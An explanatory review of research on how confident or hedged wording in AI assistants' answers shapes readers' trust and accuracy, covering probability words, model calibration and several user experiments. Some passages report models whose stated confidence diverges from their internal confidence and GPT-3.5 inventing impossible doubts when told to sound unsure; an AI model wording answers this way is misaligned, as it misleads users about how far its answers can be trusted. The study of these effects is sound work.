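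Unlike "I'm not sure, but", neither phrase expresses the speaker's own doubt. Participants also read the claims as research conclusions, with no suggestion that an AI had written them. A reader may take "the study suggests" as a scientist's caution in a journal, but may wonder whether the study exists when an assistant writes the same words.

### What percentage a word suggests

For over half a century, psychologists have asked people to put a number on words such as "likely" and "possible". They do this to study how likely a reader thinks a claim is to be true, which credibility ratings don't show.

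Groups of people assign similar average probabilities to most of these words, and Belém, Kelly and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, describe this population-level agreement as established. Individuals differ much more. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

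Readers can interpret "likely" differently enough to reverse a decision. Suppose an assistant's "likely" answers are right 65% of the time, and two equally knowledgeable readers would each be right 60% of the time without help. Both disagree with the assistant. The reader who takes "likely" to mean 50% keeps his own answer, while the one who takes it to mean 75% accepts the assistant's. The second reader does better, but only because of how he interprets the word.

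People differ especially widely in what they mean by "possible." Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, use human figures that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies. The average for "possible" was about 37%, but perhaps hardly anyone meant that, because the answers clustered near zero and near 50%. Some people seem to use the word for anything that could conceivably happen, and others for something that has a real chance. People also agree less about negative terms such as "unlikely" than about positive ones.

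Several reviews have concluded that each person at least uses words like "likely" consistently, but *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that other studies dispute even this. How people read a word also depends on context, including how common they believe the event to be. Experts and novices may therefore read "likely" differently even if they attach the same dictionary meaning to it. Unlike a patient, a haematologist who knows how often a drug causes bleeding has a figure in mind before she reads that bleeding is "possible".

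Readers' existing beliefs about a statement may have a similar effect. Petridis and colleagues, summarising Belém and colleagues, report that language models assign a phrase a higher probability when they believe the statement it accompanies, and that people show a much smaller version of the same bias. An expert has firmer beliefs about statements in her field, so she might read more confidence into "probably" when it accompanies an answer she already accepts. None of this work tested experts separately.

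Health studies differ even in the average probability that readers assign to the same word. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 33 studies of lay readers, covering 145 terms. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. In 10 of the 12 samples with data on preferences, most participants wanted numbers, alone or alongside the words.

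The European Commission has set standard meanings for words such as "common" on drug labels, which allows a rough comparison between professional usage and lay understanding. In nine of the studies, lay estimates were far higher than these official meanings. A patient who reads that a side effect is "common" may think it is much more likely than the label's writer meant. But these studies compare laypeople with a written standard, which doctors may not follow either, so they don't show how a doctor and a patient would each read "common" in the same answer from an AI assistant. Petridis and colleagues list expertise among the factors that affect how people interpret probability words, but the human averages they use don't separate specialists from other people.

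Defining probability terms in advance helps only if readers use the definitions. US intelligence guidelines assign a range to each term, with "very unlikely" covering 5% to 20%. Readers often ignore such guidelines, so Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting the definitions on 924 people. Petridis and colleagues report that participants kept to the official ranges less well for negative expressions. An analyst who uses the guidelines every day has presumably learned the ranges, but knowing them is different from knowing the subject of the report. AI assistants have no shared set of definitions that a reader could learn.

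Most of this research concerns the chance that something will happen, whereas a hedge in an assistant's answer often concerns whether the answer is right. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* points out that people use the same words for both. They may call either rain or a theory "likely", though they seldom put a number on the theory. "Ibuprofen is likely to cause bleeding in people on warfarin" could mean that most such patients would bleed, or that the assistant is fairly sure there is some risk. A novice may not realise that the sentence has two readings, while a specialist can often tell which one makes medical sense.

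### What models mean by the same words

Language models learn these words from human writing. Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven probability expressions, one at a time, and asked for a number from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, and their numbers matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

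The models also gave higher numbers than people for most of the other words. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' averages were about 5 points higher per word (the two averages add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people). For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the gap was only about 1 point. There was weak evidence that the models' upward shift was greater for negative words than for positive ones.

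If a model's wording follows the same scale, the average reader will infer a lower probability than the model's estimate. A patient told that a side effect is "unlikely" may be falsely reassured, and one told that an answer is "likely" to be right may trust it a little less than the model's estimate warrants. But a shift of 5 points is small compared with the differences between readers. The human figures are also decades old, and people may use these words differently now.

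Petridis and colleagues tested whether the models' scales were consistent. They gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the model to turn that word back into a number. A model that ignored the question and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5, GPT-5 by 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15.0. Four small models were off by more than 25.

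These tests measure how a model defines a word, which may differ from how it uses the word in an answer. Liu and Cohan found that GPT-5 was among the most consistent models when it only had to translate between words and numbers, but its phrases were a poor guide to its internal confidence once the task changed.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people understand such phrases with how GPT-4o used them. They prompted the model to express uncertainty in its answers to science questions, then calculated the probability each phrase would have to represent to best predict whether the answers were right. These are some of the results, beside average human readings from earlier research.

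| Phrase | People's reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 92% | 100% |
| "almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

When an answer contained several phrases, the method averaged their values, and it also pulled the values of similarly spelled phrases towards each other, so the fitted values aren't simple success rates. They also aren't the meanings GPT-4o would give if asked, since it was one of the 19 models that ranked probability words in the human order. The 0% for "likely" is probably a quirk of the fitting, because it would otherwise mean that answers containing the word were never right. The values also come from one set of questions and an older model.

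People hear much more confidence in "almost certain" than in "I think", but for GPT-4o's answers the fitted value of "I think" was slightly higher. This reversal is more troubling than any single figure, because a novice has only the ordinary meanings of the words and would trust "almost certain" more. An expert who kept checking the answers could eventually learn that the phrases didn't have their usual order.

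## How confident wording affects general users

A reader who can't judge an answer by its content, such as a patient asking about ibuprofen, has to rely on how sure the assistant sounds, how easily the answer reads and how much it explains. These are reasonable clues in conversation between people, who often hesitate when they don't know something and risk looking foolish if they are sure and wrong. But a language model can write a long, fluent and confident paragraph about a drug interaction whether or not it has the facts right.

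The confidence heuristic is the tendency to assume that a confident speaker is knowledgeable. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed participants two hypothetical financial advisers' estimates of the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the outcomes justified. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that this adviser knew more.

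Fluency and length can have similar effects. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that people thought writers less intelligent when their text was needlessly hard to read. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students arguments for a new exam. Students who wouldn't be affected by the exam were swayed by the number of arguments, while those who would be affected paid more attention to their quality. A novice may be unable to judge an argument's quality even when the stakes are high.

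Confidence can also make a source less credible when it turns out to be wrong. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to assess two witnesses, one sure of everything and the other sure of only some points. Participants at first found the surer witness more credible, but they favored the other after learning that both had been wrong about something the less sure witness had doubted. A reader can react this way only after discovering the mistake, which a novice often can't do without help.

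### Belief in default answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurate people believe a language model is when they can judge it only by its words. Each of 301 participants in the United States read 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some saw four-option exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

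Participants never saw the model's internal confidence. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote without any instruction about tone. They generally overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. With GPT-3.5, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they gave high ratings to answers that were often wrong. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their ratings had an AUROC of about 0.6 for all three models, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

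The models therefore held information about their own errors that didn't reach readers. These models are old, but more recent work has found a similar problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple statistical tool that could predict, from a model's internal activity, how often the model would answer a question correctly. The model's stated confidence did not reflect this information.

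### Adding "I am sure" and a longer explanation

The first experiment can't show that wording caused the overestimate, since everyone read the default explanations. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer, and 179 other people rated the results. Participants believed the "sure" answers most and the "not sure" answers least, whichever model wrote them. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was above 100 for each step between confidence levels, and the researchers treat anything over 10 as strong evidence.

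Telling GPT-3.5 to sound unsure also changed the content of its answers. One question asks what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Participants may have lost confidence partly because of invented doubts like this one.

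Each level of confidence came in three lengths: a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the bare statement. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the Bayes factor (0.23) was evidence against a difference between the two.

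The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers that happened to have the right wording, such as "not sure" when internal confidence was low. In those ratings, people's beliefs were closer to the models' accuracy than with the default explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used such an assistant, because the wording they saw was chosen without regard to accuracy. Someone who used a well-calibrated assistant for longer might learn to give its wording more weight.

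Better beliefs didn't lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The models were right about half the time overall, so participants had picked out some of the weaker answers, but they didn't know enough to improve on them. Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence didn't change this.

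Participants who saw GPT-3.5's answers scored 51%, compared with 52% for the model. They believed the model too much, but this did them little harm because they had no better information.

### Confident reasoning with errors in it

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied the tone of a model's reasoning separately from its mistakes. Each of 800 crowd workers saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

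The researchers also randomly assigned the reasoning a hedged tone (with words such as "might" and "perhaps"), a confident tone (with words such as "definitely" and "obvious"), or a neutral one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust |
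|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone reduced the odds of someone reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone. Tone had no detectable effect on agreement or trust.

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice flaws, but the table doesn't quite show this. Participants reported an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations and 15.5% of the sound ones. The average in the table is about 46%, which suggests that it includes both kinds. A confident tone may simply have made people more reluctant to report errors in any explanation, sound or flawed, without making them worse at telling the two apart. But the drop in reports was largest for reasoning with a missing step, so some of it probably came from people missing real errors.

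The verdict mattered far more than the tone. Agreement averaged about 5.1 when the verdict matched the label in the dataset and 2.5 when it didn't. Even when the reasoning was sound, 27% of people who saw a mismatched verdict reported an error, compared with 4% of those who saw a matching one. Most people have their own views about right and wrong, so they could judge the verdict without relying on tone. Tone might affect agreement more for a question about a drug interaction.

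### Flat statements and emphatic ones

An assistant can sound confident by simply stating an answer or by insisting on it. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, compared the two in a preregistered experiment with 304 US adults. Participants rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement). They then read an AI's response and could change their rating.

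The response was hedged, flat or emphatic, and the emphatic version used words such as "undoubtedly". Each response gave either one fact with one source or several facts, sources and statistics. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this.

| Tone of the response | Average movement towards the AI's position | Self-rated influence of the AI (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
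| Hedged | 10.6 points | 56.7 |
| Flat | 15.6 points | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 61.9 |

Flat responses roughly doubled the odds that people would change sides, compared with hedged ones. Emphatic responses didn't reliably raise those odds. More detailed responses raised them by a factor of about 2.4, an effect at least as large as that of tone.

Wu and colleagues suggest that too much confidence makes a response less persuasive. They cite an experiment by Xu, Song and Lee in which people trusted an AI more, and did better, when it expressed a suitable amount of uncertainty than when it was overly confident. But Wu and colleagues compared flat and emphatic responses only with hedged ones and reported no direct test of flat against emphatic, so the 2.4-point gap between those two could be due to chance. At least in their experiment, "undoubtedly" doesn't seem to have made a plain statement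 more convincing.

The experiment can't show whether confident wording leads people to accept false claims, because moving towards the AI's position on factual questions always meant moving towards the truth. Participants' accuracy on these questions rose from 63% to 80%. The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, which probably removed some of the people who followed the AI least. Across both tasks, people moved away from the AI's position after 22.7% of hedged responses and about 17.5% of other responses.

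### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when an AI's confidence, shown as a percentage rather than in words, doesn't match its accuracy. In the first of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence score and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its confidence scores averaged 60% for one, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

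After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more photos. A second experiment repeated this procedure with another 126 people, but the researchers told them before practice how well calibrated the AI was. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been.

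| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Switched to the AI when it was wrong | Switched to the AI when it was right | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 16.7% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 27.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 26.8% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 19.7% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 27.3% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 19.6% | 8.0 points |

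The switching rates appear to be shares of all the AI's wrong answers or all its right answers, including those the participant already agreed with and so couldn't switch to. The rates therefore look low and aren't the same as RAIR or RSR, but they still allow comparisons between groups.

Without help, few people noticed that the AI was miscalibrated. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI identified it as overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI identified it as underconfident. Picking one of the three descriptions at random would have produced about 14 correct answers in each group. Most participants thought the AI was well calibrated, and they trusted it about as much as people with a well-calibrated AI did.

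The AI's overconfidence made people switch to wrong answers more often (41% of the time instead of 28%) but had almost no effect on how often they switched to right ones. This is better evidence of over-trust than a belief rating, because people ended up with more wrong answers. Underconfidence made people turn down right answers but did not reduce how often they switched to wrong ones.

When the researchers explained the AI's calibration and gave feedback, 74% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. The informed group switched to both wrong and right answers less often than the uninformed group, and its accuracy gain was not significantly different. Its trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4 out of 7, compared with 5.2 in the uninformed group, although the AI was equally accurate for both. Trust was also 4.4 among people told that their AI was underconfident,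 so participants don't seem to have been reacting only to overconfidence.

The warning may have been too strong. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off a confidence score of 80% would be left with 60%. People got about 65% of these photos right without the AI, so that person would have had a reason to keep their own answer, even though the AI was right 70% of the time.

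Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues also compared people across two experiments instead of randomly choosing who got the extra information. People might find overconfidence even harder to detect in wording than in percentages, because "I am confident" is harder to compare with a record of right and wrong answers.

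### Whether knowledge makes a difference

These experiments give some support to the idea that general users trust confidence too much. They can't show whether novices are especially prone to this, because none of the four tested participants' knowledge separately from the task.

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate what percentage of questions they would get right in each subject. Those who estimated above 50% misjudged GPT-3.5's accuracy by about as much as everyone else (28.9 points against 29.2). They were slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.600 against 0.579), but there was no real evidence that this difference was more than chance. The results for PaLM 2 were similar.

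The median estimate was between 30% and 45%, depending on the subject, and guessing would give 25%, so the participants can't have included many specialists. A physicist would have recognised that GPT-3.5's doubts about the two carts were nonsense. Averaging over general users could hide a large difference between physicists and people who had never studied physics.

Li and colleagues asked participants to rate how well they knew the three cities, and the average rating was about 2.2 out of 5. They used these ratings to check that the groups were alike. Park and colleagues did not measure expertise in detail and relied on random assignment to spread it across the tones. Random assignment makes the comparison between tones fair, but it doesn't show whether a confident tone affects some readers more than others.

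In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people with weaker initial beliefs moved further towards the AI's position, and the tone of its response affected them more. Novices are often unsure, so tone might sway them more easily. But people can hold strong beliefs about things they know little about, and the slider's limited range may account for part of the result. Someone who starts at 95 and reads a response that agrees with her can move only five points closer, however confident the response sounds.

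## How hedged wording affects general users

The AI in Wu and colleagues' experiment was right on every factual claim, so a hedge that made people resist one of those claims could only do harm. To find out whether hedges help, researchers need an AI that is sometimes wrong. They can hedge its answers at random, hedge the answers they know to be wrong, or hedge based on the model's own uncertainty. The experiments that have tried these methods used general users and did not compare novices with experts.

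### Random hedges on medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested 404 crowd workers in the United States in September 2023. Their eight yes-or-no questions included whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles, and whether the drug dupilumab won US approval for asthma before chronic sinus inflammation. The researchers checked that popular search engines did not answer any of the questions directly. Participants could use any source. The AI's answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and included links, and four of the eight answers were right.

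The researchers randomly assigned 104 people to see only unhedged answers, 92 to see first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") on half of the answers, and 94 to see impersonal hedges ("It's unclear, but it seems like") on half. They chose at random which answers to hedge. The other 114 people never saw the AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
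| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to depend on the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reliably made people less likely to agree with the AI's answers and less confident in them, and made people's own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ reliably on any of these three measures, so the results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The groups did differ in how willing people were to depend on the AI, which only first-person hedges reduced.

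These hedges were hard to miss because they replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer. About nine in ten people in the hedged groups said afterwards that they had noticed the hedges, though the question quoted an example of one, which may have prompted some to say yes. The researchers also excluded 252 of the 656 people who finished the study, many for failing a check on which questions they had answered. The remaining participants were probably more attentive than ordinary users, who might overlook a "probably" in the middle of a paragraph.

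### Why accuracy rose

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as an unhedged one. The nine-point gain therefore can't have come from people using the hedges to pick out the AI's mistakes.

The AI was right half the time, while people without it were right about three-quarters of the time, mostly by searching the internet. By the rule in the worked example, participants should have ignored the AI whether it hedged or not. Anything that made them rely on it less, even a general warning or a broken link, was likely to raise their accuracy. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random to compare reactions to the same answer with and without one, and they acknowledge that the AI's low accuracy and poor calibration may have affected the results.

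An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows the share of the AI's answers that people accepted or, for people who never saw the AI, how often they reached the same answer on their own.

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% | 42.6 points |
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
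| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.9% | 56.4% | 36.5 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Both kinds of hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones, so discrimination rose by four or five points. Because a random hedge contains no information about whether an answer is right, the improvement probably came from what people did after reading it. In the first-person group, 34% reported doing their own search after a hedged answer, compared with 23% after an unhedged one. People in the group without the AI could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well by searching.

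A large part of the first-person group's advantage came from answers without a hedge. This group accepted 56% of the wrong unhedged answers, while people who never saw a hedge accepted 67%. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people warier of the AI's other answers too. The impersonal group showed no such effect, accepting 67% of the wrong unhedged answers.

The difference may come from how people interpreted the hedges. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the AI's uncertainty to its own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group were more likely to attribute it to conflicting sources or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3% in the first-person group). People who think the AI is limited have a reason to doubt all of its answers, rather than only its answer to a hard question.

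The effect on unhedged answers also explains why researchers have summarised the experiment differently. Poelitz and colleagues cite it as showing that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. That is true within the first-person group, which got 75.7% right after a hedged answer and 73.6% right after an unhedged one, a difference that could be due to chance. But overall, that group was reliably more accurate than people who saw no hedges.

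The figures for right and wrong answers are less certain than the overall result. They come from only four questions of each kind, and Kim and colleagues reported no significance tests for them.

### What the same reactions would do with a better AI

These acceptance rates allow a rough estimate of how random hedges would affect accuracy if the AI were right more often. In the impersonal group, a hedge made people 15.2 points more likely to get the question right when the AI was wrong, and 11.7 points less likely when it was right. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, these hedges would lower accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is about 69%. With an AI that was right 80% of the time, impersonal hedges would lower accuracy on hedged answers by about six points, and first-person hedges by about one point.

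Better-placed hedges would help more, though perhaps not much more. If the AI in this experiment had put an impersonal hedge on every wrong answer and on no right ones, and people had reacted as they did to the random hedges, they would have got about 71% of the questions right, compared with 64% with no hedges. The group without the AI also got about 71% right when the two kinds of question are averaged in the same way. People who discovered how reliable the hedges were might do much better by rejecting every hedged answer, but nobody in the experiment could have learned this.

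Models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, but not reliably. Sadi and colleagues found that their five models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. If an AI that was right half the time hedged at those rates, and people reacted as they did in the medical experiment, the hedges would raise accuracy by only about one point, because most wrong answers would have no hedge.

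Earlier studies of numerical confidence show that informative signals don't always improve decisions either. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people accepted an AI's recommendations more often when its confidence was high. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low. Kim and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Bansal and colleagues, who found that displaying an AI's confidence improved how well people judged sentiment and answered questions. Whether a signal helps people therefore depends partly on whether they know things the AI doesn't, so field knowledge could matter too.

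### Moderate hedging in a word game

People may react differently when the task is less factual. In *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), Xu, Song and Lee tested 156 people on Codenames, a party game in which players work out which words on a board match a one-word clue. Participants had help from a simulated language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty, whatever the model's accuracy.

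Medium uncertainty helped players most, both when the model was often wrong and when it was usually right. If players had mainly needed calibrated wording, strong doubt should have worked best for the less accurate model and confident wording for the more accurate one, so something other than calibration probably explains the result. Moderate doubt may have encouraged players to think about a suggestion without dismissing it. In their comments, players noticed differences in uncertainty at different levels of accuracy, but the researchers' measures didn't fully capture this.

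The result seems to conflict with the medical experiment, in which first-person hedges made people less willing to depend on the AI, but the two experiments may have compared hedges with different things. Kim and colleagues compared them with a plain "Yes" or "No". Xu and colleagues' low-uncertainty assistant may have used more emphatic wording, since they give "I'm sure that" as an example of how language models express certainty. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that such emphasis doesn't make a flat statement more persuasive. "I'm not sure, but" might also count as high uncertainty in the word game, where we would expect it to do worse than a milder hedge.

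The tasks also differ in how much certainty people expect. Suggestions in Codenames, a word game, are guesses, so a little doubt sounds appropriate, but a person who asks whether a drug has a certain side effect expects the AI to know and may take doubt as a sign that the AI is no use. Codenames also needs only a general vocabulary, so it can't show how specialists react to moderate hedging in their own field.

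Music recommendations are also partly guesswork. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which a conversational music recommender expressed its confidence through words and colours, and the researchers varied how well that confidence matched its accuracy. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though people could still rely on the system too little. Calibration mattered in that experiment but apparently not in the word game, so the best amount of hedging for one task may not suit another.

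Expressing uncertainty can also have no effect on trust. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, showed 606 people a video of a first responder using a chatbot in an emergency. They told some viewers that the chatbot was about 75% reliable, and for others they also coloured its text to show which information was more or less certain. Average trust was between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 7 in every group, including the one told nothing about reliability. But people in that group already estimated that the chatbot was right about 69% of the time, so the 75% figure gave viewers little reason to change their minds. Only about half to three-fifths of those given the reliability information remembered it. The study used numbers and colours, so it isn't direct evidence about hedged wording.

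### Hedges placed on known errors

Poelitz and colleagues used their knowledge of which answers were wrong to decide where the AI should hedge, so the hedges they tested matched its errors much better than random ones would. Their 210 participants in the United Kingdom judged recordings of the puzzle task. In this task, only the helper, who gave the instructions, could see the target pattern, and only the AI could see the 24 similar-looking pieces. If the helper asked for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces matched, the AI might pick the wrong one without mentioning that there were two.

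Participants took the helper's point of view. They estimated how likely it was that the AI had chosen the intended piece and rated how confident it sounded. They also said whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. The AI was right on only about 36% of the placements.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. One had the AI's original messages. Another added a precise description of the piece the AI had chosen. Two others added both the description and a hedge to some messages. The last kept the original messages and let participants see the AI's board.

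For the first hedged version, called "hedged" in the study, the researchers used the true answers to add a hedge to about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones. No real assistant could do this, because it requires knowing which placements are wrong.

For the "self-hedged" version, they prompted the model separately to estimate how likely each piece was to be the intended one. They added a hedge whenever the model's probabilities were spread widely enough over different pieces. They set the threshold so that about half of the AI's original placements would get a hedge, close to the share that were wrong. A real assistant could use this method, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

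| Version | Estimated chance of being right (0–100) | Difference between right and wrong placements | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 77.6 | −0.1 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Description | 67.3 | 16.8 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges on known errors | 56.1 | 27.7 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 61.5 | 8.8 | 60.1% | 50.2% |
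| Original message, board visible | 53.7 | 26.6 | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell correct placements from incorrect ones at all. With descriptions and hedges on known errors, they rated correct placements 27.7 points higher than incorrect ones and did about as well as people who could see the board.

The hedges don't account for all of this. The description alone produced a difference of 16.8 points, because people could compare the piece the AI described with the one the helper had asked for. Adding the hedges raised the difference by another 10.9 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that the hedges changed what people said they would do. Acceptance of wrong placements fell from 57% to 36% with the hedges, though this drop only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

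As in the medical experiment, seeing hedges on some answers also affected how people treated answers without them. Participants accepted 51% of the unhedged wrong placements in the description version, but 37% of the same placements when the AI hedged on others. They also thought the AI sounded less sure in unhedged messages when it hedged on others.

### Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty

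The self-hedged AI sounded about as doubtful as the one with hedges on known errors (56.6 against 58.5 out of 100). But participants' ratings separated right from wrong placements by only 8.8 points, 19 points less than with hedges on known errors. That separation was also smaller than the 16.8 points for the description alone, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The self-hedges were poorly targeted. Of the 42 placements with a self-hedge, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all placements were wrong, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. On the placements used in this experiment, the model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

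Poelitz and colleagues found one reason why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When the board included pieces similar to the intended one, models made many more errors, but their uncertainty barely rose. A model would often shift most of its probability to the wrong piece instead of spreading it over several similar ones. It was then almost as certain of the wrong piece as it had been of the right one, so a rule based on its uncertainty could detect little. Vague instructions, however, did make models noticeably less certain. A hedge based on this kind of uncertainty may therefore warn of an unclear question but miss cases where the model confidently confuses similar things.

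Participants could not have known how the researchers had placed the hedges. They seem to have treated a hedge as a reason for caution in both versions, and the placement determined whether caution helped them. This supports part of the idea that general users benefit from good hedges, since readers need no special skill to benefit when hedges fall only on errors. It also means readers can't easily protect themselves from bad hedges, because a misplaced "I'm not sure" looks the same as a well-placed one.

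The experiment used recordings, so participants never saw what happened after their choices. They also couldn't look up the right piece the way someone with a medical question could look up a drug.

### Whether people reject right answers because of a hedge

Testing the claim that hedging leads novices to reject correct answers requires comparing how often they accept correct answers with and without a hedge. Two experiments allow this comparison.

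| Experiment and hedge | Right answers accepted without a hedge | Right answers accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person | 92.9% | 89.2% |
| Kim and colleagues, impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, from the model's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The figures for the medical questions compare hedged and unhedged answers within the same group of participants. (The paper's text gives 92.2% instead of 92.9% for unhedged answers in the first-person group, which would make the loss slightly smaller.) The figures for the puzzle compare the same correct placements between two groups, one that saw the hedge and one that saw only the description.

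The losses in the medical experiment were modest. On average, two of the AI's four right answers had a hedge, so impersonal hedges reduced each participant's right answers by about a quarter of one answer over the whole session. They also reduced each participant's wrong answers by slightly more than a quarter of one answer. First-person hedges reduced right answers by less than a tenth of one answer per person.

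The hedge removed some of the benefit of a right answer, but there is no sign that it made people worse off than if they had never read the answer, so "throwing away" is also too strong a description. People who never saw the AI got 77.9% of these same questions right, while those who saw a right answer with a hedge got 83% or 89% right, depending on the hedge.

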